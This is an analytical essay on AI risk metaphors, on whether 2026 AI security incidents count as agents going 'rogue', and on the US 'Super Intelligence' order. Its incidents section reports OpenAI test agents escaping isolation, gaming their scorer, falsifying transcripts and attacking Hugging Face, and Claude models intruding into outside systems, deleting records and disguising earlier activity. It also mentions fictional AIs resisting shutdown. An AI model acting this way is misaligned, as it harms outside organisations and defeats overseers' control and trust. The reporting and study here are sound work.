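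The genie metaphor is useful because it attributes the danger to mistaken instructions rather than malice. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes Russell's remark that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. But Midas got what he asked for, and a trained system may not provide even that. The agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place did not pursue the goal its trainers had rewarded, and wording that goal better would not have helped.

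In another departure from the folktale, *The Two Genie Game* (2026) describes a genie trained to maximise the wisher's belief that the wish has come true. The genie corresponds to a model trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. Raters reward what looks right to them, so the training can favour an answer that is merely convincing.

Many current failures also don't seem well described as an AI taking instructions too literally. GPT-4o, for example, rejected the cancer-cure plan that Thorstad put to it. Agents seem more likely to understand a request but cause damage while carrying it out.

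In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) distinguish a "Dionysus" genie from a "golem" genie. A Dionysus genie does the wrong thing, such as buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A golem genie does the right thing but harms others to do it. In one real case they report, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

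The proposed coefficient would measure the gap between what a reasonable person would take a request to mean and what the agent did. Testers would put agents in sealed copies of real systems, offer them tempting shortcuts, and include some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and an agent couldn't earn a perfect score by refusing everything. They would also run the same model inside different software, because the tools and permissions around a model partly determine what it can get wrong.

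So far this is a design for a test, with no formula or results. Scores would also depend on whether judges agree about what is reasonable. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, predicts that agents will get better at avoiding such behaviour, as they have at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If he is right, the comparison will describe everyday products less accurately. It could still apply to a superintelligence, because one rare failure might be catastrophic.

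### The Terminator and misalignment

*The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) are mostly about androids that travel through time, but their backstory is about a military computer network called Skynet. The pseudonymous writer skluug, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the lines that explain it. They match the three conditions for loss of control surprisingly well:

- **Opportunity:** the military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and removes human decisions from it.
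- **Capability:** Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes "a new order of intelligence".
- **Propensity:** its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and "Skynet fights back".

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, 25 days after it goes online. The technical argument has no such moment of awakening, because goal-directedness and autonomy come in degrees, and a system could resist shutdown without being aware of anything. The films also give the AI robot bodies. Most people remember an android with a gun, although Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear missiles that people had connected to it.

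skluug reads the Skynet plot as an example of instrumental convergence, in which survival is a means to some further goal. But the lines quoted in the post mention only the threat from people, not the goal that Skynet's survival serves. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better example. It turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it, because it considers disconnection a danger to the ship's mission.

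The Terminator comparison is also used in a different debate, about autonomous weapons. Reynolds (2023) reports that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", and that Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators". Both were concerned about what happens when armed forces let machines decide to kill. This question concerns permitted autonomy and would arise even if every weapon did exactly what its owners intended.

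### Whether to reject the comparison

Many people who warn about AI reject the Terminator comparison. In the 2017 talk, Soares recommended Mickey's broom as a much better metaphor. He recalled that a news article had once printed a picture of the Terminator next to a quote of him making fun of such pictures. *1hr talk intro to AGI safety* likewise calls *The Terminator* the wrong film to think about and *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* the right one.

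They object mainly to the idea that machines will come to hate people. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneous malice a cartoon fear that nobody in the field holds. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

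skluug replies that the critics have misremembered the films. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and nothing in the lines about its motive mentions hatred. The underlying worry is also the same, since AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. An expert who denies the resemblance and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious.

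The post concedes other differences. People in the films have a fighting chance, which they might not have against a superintelligence, so the real risk might be "worse than Terminator". Some researchers also expect a slower failure. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews used two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the film. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuasion. Christiano later clarified that he meant control over resources in general, including the military, and that this scenario is more like *The Terminator*.

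skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but this doesn't settle whether the comparison is a good one. Someone who pictures android soldiers may conclude that AI is safe as long as nobody builds them, although a system could do great damage through computer networks alone. Curtin, in *Apocalypse Delayed*, quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at Caltech, who accepts that AI could cause a lot of harm but calls the details of such films "completely ludicrous". Piper's cigarette company has the opposite weakness. It captures the commercial incentive to sell something dangerous but omits the possibility that the product resists control.

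skluug suspects that most critics simply don't want to sound silly, and considers this dishonest. But a speaker with two minutes of an official's time has to choose which similarities to mention, and can avoid the film without saying anything false. Whether the comparison makes people take the risk more or less seriously is a question for experiments.

The psychologist Steven Pinker lists Pandora, Frankenstein, the sorcerer's apprentice and HAL alongside the Y2K computer bug as fears that always find an audience, and argues that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a good objection to stories about machines that crave dominance, since human ambition is a product of evolution. But it doesn't apply to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom floods the workshop without wanting to dominate anyone.

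### Alien minds, parrots and tools

Shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, are shapeless creatures bred as servants that turned on their makers. In late 2022, social media users began drawing language models as a shoggoth holding up a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the model after pretraining, and the mask for the later training that makes it polite and helpful. The picture expresses the hypothesis that later training may change what users see without changing the underlying model much.

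Similar language appears in more formal settings. OpenAI's Pachocki called his September essay *An Alien Mind*. In his TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers and says that nobody understands how they do what they do.

Calling a system "alien" combines two claims, that it is unlike people and that people can't understand it. Soares illustrates the first with planes, which don't heal or reproduce but carry far more than birds. Engineers understand planes very well, so a machine can be unlike a living thing and still be understood. Researchers can also partly read a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used it to reconstruct a rough map of the grid their model was navigating. The mask metaphor is misleading too, because later training adjusts the same weights as pretraining rather than adding a separate layer on top. Researchers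 have to measure how deep those changes go.

"Stochastic parrot" was meant to deflate such claims. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021 for a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to their meaning. OpenAI's Sam Altman joked in a 2022 tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The phrase is a fair warning against treating fluent text as proof of understanding. But the new mathematical proofs of 2026 challenge the inference that language models can only repeat what they have read. The metaphor also describes only how a model produces text, and software that carries out that text as commands can do things like delete a database.

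Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god", because warm and human-like images may encourage people to rely on AI too much. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) warns that the metaphors people choose affect whether they trust AI systems too much or use them too little. "Tool" suited the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and it rightly keeps responsibility with people. It is less suitable for an agent with full automatic approval because, unlike a hammer, a coding agent left alone overnight may take hundreds of actions.

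### How a metaphor can suggest a remedy

*AI is Like…* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI and what each one emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI a product, for example, makes product-safety law seem the natural remedy, but that law may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads officials to think about arms races and proliferation. Calling it a black box draws attention to its opacity, but can hide the human decisions behind it and make it seem impossible to change.

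The choice of metaphor can decide legal questions. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. In the United States, if a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, the AI company might get the legal protection that websites have for other people's content. If the court treats the chatbot as an author, the company could be liable for what the chatbot writes.

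The metaphors of risk also suggest remedies. The genie suggests better instructions, or an agent that checks before it acts. The golem suggests an off-switch. A chain reaction suggests limits on the ingredients, such as computing power, and Pandora's box suggests keeping model weights private. The Terminator suggests banning robot soldiers, although Skynet's story is a better argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. If AI is only a tool, the obvious remedy is to hold its user responsible. None of these remedies would be enough alone. For example, an off-switch doesn't help the owner of the bottle factory, because he doesn't know he should use it.

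A metaphor can suggest false things about its subject, though Maas is right that the metaphor as a whole can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. In one copyright case, artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they were trained on. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and compared them instead to an art inspector who measures every picture. Whether a model contains copies is a factual question that a court can examine without choosing between the two comparisons.

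Technical terms can steer policy too. "Frontier model", the usual name for the most capable systems, suggests unexplored and lawless territory. Maas also cites research finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. The researchers who found this suggest that defining AI by human-like performance may direct policymakers' attention towards future threats.

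## The word "rogue" and the AI security incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking ability got into the computer systems of outside organisations. Many headlines said the agents had "gone rogue". Investigators have since studied the transcripts, which record the agents' actions and written reasoning, so readers can compare that description with what the agents did.

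### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. Its instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

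Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers reached private databases and code. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

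The board involved at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched (1,200 out of at least 20,000). But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% took part in the attack.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

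| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting its target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out what the flags were. But they believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

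Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none of those agents did.

At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the scorer, and they found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

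These findings are preliminary. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in the table carefully, and they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

### Anthropic's four incidents

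On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It added a fourth incident in September. All four happened in exercises where the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The model was told in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

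| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Got into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that it was in a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
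| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that account and said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause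 harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

Its researchers re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the re-runs.

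The finding on concealment does not cover a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to the institute's incident report, the agent invented human identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

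### "Broke out", "secret" and "civilizations"

The website TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue and hacked three organizations". Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) told executives that 1,200 agents from OpenAI "broke out", set up a "secret message board" and attacked Hugging Face. This wording attributes the attack to every agent on the board, though about 500 of them did not take part. "Secret" also suggests the agents were hiding the board from people, but the investigators found little evidence of this. Wijk and colleagues call the board "unsanctioned", which means only that nobody had approved it.

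"Broke out" is accurate for the OpenAI agents. Furze (2026) explains in *Rogue AI* that OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet, and the isolation failed. The phrase doesn't fit Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was already open, or the AISI case, where the testers had provided it. "Escaped" is misleading for all of them, because the agents reached other organisations' computers over a network without moving the model itself.

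The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, called this account "dangerously misleading". Patel had some grounds for the comparison, since the agents created mailboxes, rules for pausing one another's work, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. But they built these within a week, mainly to get passing scores on a test.

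### The incidents, property by property

The incidents are strong evidence of capability, but not of superintelligence. The agents got into the systems of real organisations, and Wijk and colleagues think the group on the board achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many domains, and this group worked in one domain and misunderstood how its test was scored. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

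The evidence of goal-directedness is also strong. One agent that coordinated hundreds of others was looking for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it had assigned found none. Mythos 5 tried to find money online to pay for a step in its task. This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since it sought the money only as a means to complete the task.

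The agents did not give survival the same priority. Some accepted "permadeath", the board's term for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but could help others cheat. One agent with a large budget of remaining work wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed to end its run early for the group. This behavior differs from that of rogue machines in fiction, which usually fight to stay switched on.

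The willingness of OpenAI's agents to help one another cheat, which nobody had told them to do, also complicates the claim that they were only pursuing their assigned task. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain this behavior, but the investigators did not test that explanation. Anthropic's finding of no goals beyond the task therefore may not apply to OpenAI's agents.

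The autonomy the agents exhibited differed from the autonomy they were permitted. OpenAI allowed some agents to run for days without supervision but restricted the method they could use, and the agents broke that restriction. Anthropic's prompts left more room for confusion because they told Claude that it had no internet access but did not limit where it could look for the flag.

People temporarily lost control of the OpenAI agents. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced an internal system that agents had been using to leave one another messages, which erased an earlier message board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and within about a day agents were communicating again. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators think an unexpected outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some noticed that their access no longer worked and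 waited. Agents continued to intrude into OpenAI's own systems after that date.

| Description | OpenAI's agents in July | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Yes | Yes |
| Broke out of isolation | Yes | No, the connection was open |
| Knowingly exceeded their instructions | Yes, often | Unclear, because the prompts set no scope |
| Deceptive | Towards the scorer, and rarely towards people | No concealment found |
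| Pursued aims nobody had assigned | Partly, by helping one another | No evidence |
| Beyond human control | For several days | Not tested, since Anthropic found the incidents afterwards |
| Superintelligent | No | No |

"Rogue" can mean several of these things at once, and headlines rarely make clear which meaning is intended. The evidence supports calling many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face rogue in the sense that they knowingly did something outside their instructions. It does not support the claim that an agent in any of these incidents turned against its makers to pursue its own ambitions.

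### The case against "rogue"

On 23 September, the Associated Press (AP) posted guidance from its stylebook, which many news organisations follow. The AP asked journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics and said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). Meir had announced similar advice in 2023, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, with a reminder that people build these systems and bring their own biases and aims to the work.

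The AP does accept that agents are designed to act autonomously. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the stylebook defined them in those words in May. This is consistent with the September post, because working without human involvement does not require human feelings.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli applies the AP's advice to the word "rogue" and argues that such language removes accountability for flaws that people designed into the systems. She compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password required only a surname and room number. The child merely had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation", and nobody would say that the child had escaped containment.

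Navaroli's comparison to a child is a good answer to talk of superintelligence, since an intruder may need only persistence and a weak barrier. But she needs the word "motivation" to explain why the child kept trying, and that word is as human as "want". Her example therefore supports dropping the dramatic word "rogue" more than it supports dropping the language of goals.

Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is "great for clickbait headlines" but obscures important issues, including how companies disclose incidents. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months, without saying so, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to communicate.

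The Hugging Face case also supports this criticism. OpenAI set tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, switched off safeguards against hacking for the test, and restarted it at a very large scale shortly after a security problem. Anthropic used a test environment with an open connection and wrote prompts that set no scope. People made all these choices, but the phrase "the AI went rogue" omits them. The wording may also affect whom readers blame. Petersen, in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, cites evidence that people who see an AI system as an agent can hold its company less responsible.

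Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, makes the stronger claim that the agents broke no prohibition. He takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something forbidden, and he thinks nothing known about the incidents suggests this. His main examples are later cases in which OpenAI agents doing routine research hacked into websites, including government ones. He may be right about some of those, but the claim is wrong for the Hugging Face incident, where the instructions ruled out other methods and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

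Archer and Suhendra (2026) raise a more philosophical objection in their essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question an absurd plan, so apparently rogue behaviour shows the limits of AI's generality. In their view, language models can only extend a story that is already under way.

The transcripts fit this account only in part. Some agents questioned what they were doing. One refused to join, and Anthropic's internal model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. More often, agents recognised the problem and carried on. That is worrying whether or not it counts as a failure of generality, because the harm to an organisation whose data is stolen is the same either way. Furze also rejects the word "rogue" but considers this a reason for more concern, because the harm did not require a rebellious machine.

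### The case for describing agents by their goals

Several people at AI companies objected to the AP's post. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described a fictional robot as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs clearly think and understand, given the mathematical problems they can solve by themselves.

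The four verbs in the AP's sentence require different kinds of evidence. Solving a hard problem is evidence of understanding in a practical sense, but not of feeling. "Want" can be a claim about inner experience or, as in Dennett's intentional stance, a way to predict behaviour. The AP can reasonably tell reporters not to claim that AI systems experience wanting, but the predictive use of the word has helped explain these incidents.

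In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) defends using human-like descriptions to predict what agents will do. He says that people who think of agents as broadly human-like would expect them to form teams, follow leaders and make sacrifices for the group, while people who think of them as ordinary programs need a new theory for each behaviour. He also argues that human-like language doesn't excuse companies, since OpenAI would still be responsible if a group of its overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face.

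His prediction argument relies partly on hindsight. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was willing to describe agents by their goals, but she still got the goal partly wrong. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out and wanted to steal answers, perhaps leaving notes for one another. The scale of the cooperation and the agents' interest in the scorer both surprised her. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack "a major warning shot".

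The human comparison also wrongly suggests that an agent would have reported the break-in. If 1,200 employees had discovered that their colleagues were breaking into another company, at least one would probably have told somebody, but none of the agents did. Someone who relied on the comparison would therefore have underestimated the danger. It is more accurate to make the narrower prediction that an agent trained to get high scores will look for whatever produces a passing score, and will report a problem only if training has made it do so.

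The intern analogy is right about responsibility in principle, but Navaroli and Higgins are concerned with what readers infer, and a reader may blame the agent even when the company is legally responsible. A writer can prevent this by naming the company. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by their function and assigning agency to the people who use them. For the Hugging Face attack, a writer following this advice might write "OpenAI ran a hacking test whose software broke into another company's systems". This is accurate about who was responsible, but it omits that many agents had recognised the attack as out of scope, so a reader might think the software had simply malfunctioned.

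Anthropic's first account shows why such an omission matters. If the incidents had been only operational failures, closing the internet connection would have fixed the problem. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, the tendency remained without the faulty connection, so a description that mentioned only the connection would have missed it.

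Davis warns in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can also exaggerate the threat. "Rogue" does this when it suggests hatred or a bid for freedom. "Reckless", as Anthropic defines it, is less likely to do so because it names a tendency that testers can measure. A short headline can describe both the conduct and the company's role without either word: "OpenAI's test agents hacked another company while trying to cheat."

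## "Super Intelligence" as an official and legal term

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the US executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its official writing. The new name covers every system that federal law already defines as AI, however weak. Other laws and bills base extra rules on a system's computing power, capability or autonomy, and some of their definitions are much closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence.

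### What the executive order changes

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (Executive Order 14434, 2026) applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) quotes a clause stating that the executive branch will "no longer acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies.

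Trump had introduced the name a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. It replaces "artificial intelligence", a name that the computer scientist John McCarthy had used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

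*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's justification for the change, which is that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But the order's definition covers everything that counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, not only frontier systems. An earlier Trump order (Federal Register, 2025) uses the same section to define "artificial intelligence", so the two orders use different names for the same systems.

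Section 9401(3) comes from a law that set up a programme to coordinate federal AI research. The section defines AI as a machine-based system that can, given human-defined objectives, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems take in information about their surroundings, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to propose options. This broad definition does little harm in a research programme, because at worst the programme coordinates a few more projects than it needs to.

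### Why a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence

Suppose an email filter learns from labelled messages that the word "lottery" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of other mail. If half of all mail is spam, the probability that a message containing the word is spam is:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.001) ≈ 98%

The filter then moves the message to the junk folder. It has made a prediction and a decision to meet an objective that people defined, and it has changed a virtual environment, the inbox. It also built a simple model from its examples by automated analysis. It therefore meets the statutory definition of AI and counts as Super Intelligence under the order.

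A spam filter that only checks senders against a manually entered list probably doesn't qualify as "Super Intelligence", because it builds no model. The term's threshold therefore lies between this kind of filter and spam filters that do build a model, far below the level at which researchers begin to disagree about what counts as superintelligence.

The phrase "human-defined objectives" raises a different problem, because the systems that most worry safety researchers pursue objectives nobody defined. A court would probably still count a misaligned system as AI, because it *can* work towards objectives that people set, even if it also pursues others. European and Californian law avoid the question by referring to "explicit or implicit" objectives.

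### The deadline for a statutory definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal must also cover any further executive action and possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes.

Wiley expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In that speech, Kratsios emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. Those priorities don't indicate how capable a system would have to be to count as "Super Intelligence".

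It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. On 6 December, Giella still defined the term using the borrowed definition. A proposal would have no legal force until Congress enacted it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has predicted that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage would require a threshold, and the order does not contain one.

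### How agencies use the term

Giella found that officials had mostly complied, though both terms still appear on government websites. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times later on the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, says it is updating its communications.

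In October, Trump called anyone who still used the old term, "artificial intelligence", "the enemy". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reported that the White House itself had not stopped using it. The menu on the White House page carrying the order links to "Lead the World in AI" and AI.gov. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate. The day after the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

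Some of this mixing is unavoidable, because an agency that quotes a statute has to use the statute's words. Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not all. For example, a company may be required by contract to disclose its use of AI, and then receive a federal questionnaire about its use of SI. At present it should give the same answer to both, but that could change if Congress defines SI more narrowly.

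The new usage also makes the older meaning harder to express. Both senses appear in Giella's article, where the White House has launched a competition for children to explore super intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence that is a thousand times smarter than they are. The two terms sound the same and differ in writing only by capital letters and a space.

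Guy Zidkia, the founder of an AI company, defended the name to Giella, saying it reflects AI's move from specialised tools towards more versatile systems. AI has become more general, but the order gives the same name to a frontier model and a spam filter from 2003, so the name doesn't help anyone see that change.

### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the accord was a separate document from the order. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The other three, according to Stanciuc, were Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google.

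The companies that signed the "Super Intelligence" accord agreed to internal controls, independent outside assessments and board oversight, including of cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

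The accord has the new term in its title, but its commitments apply to frontier models. The order's definition of Super Intelligence covers a learned spam filter in Google's email service, but Google did not promise to have outsiders assess the filter. The accord's drafters therefore still needed another term for the systems that concerned them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

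### What a legal definition needs

A law that imposes duties needs a clearer definition of superintelligence than research does, because research definitions carry no penalties. Companies must be able to work out in advance whether the duties apply to them, preferably before they spend money on training. US courts can strike down a law that carries penalties if it is too vague to give fair notice of what it forbids. The regulator also needs evidence it can obtain and check, and someone needs the authority to settle disputes and update the standard.

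A legal definition also has to suit the duty attached to it. Section 9401(3) would be far too broad for a ban, because it would outlaw spam filters. On 23 September, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. A court would apply whatever definition a ban contained, but someone who had learned the term from a federal website could easily think Sanders wanted to ban all AI.

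The same administration has also set a threshold based on capability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June order published in the Federal Register, created a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to train for, but it also prevents companies from testing their own models against it. The framework partly solves this by letting companies ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify.

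### Superintelligence in congressional bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, contains a definition of artificial superintelligence. A system qualifies if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
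- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

This definition combines capability, goal-directedness and autonomy, which most research definitions keep separate. Its standard for capability is low, because a system could meet it by only matching people across most domains, which would count as AGI under most of the definitions described earlier. The autonomy condition seems to exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI, but the wording about easy modification might include it, because developers can often turn such a model into an agent.

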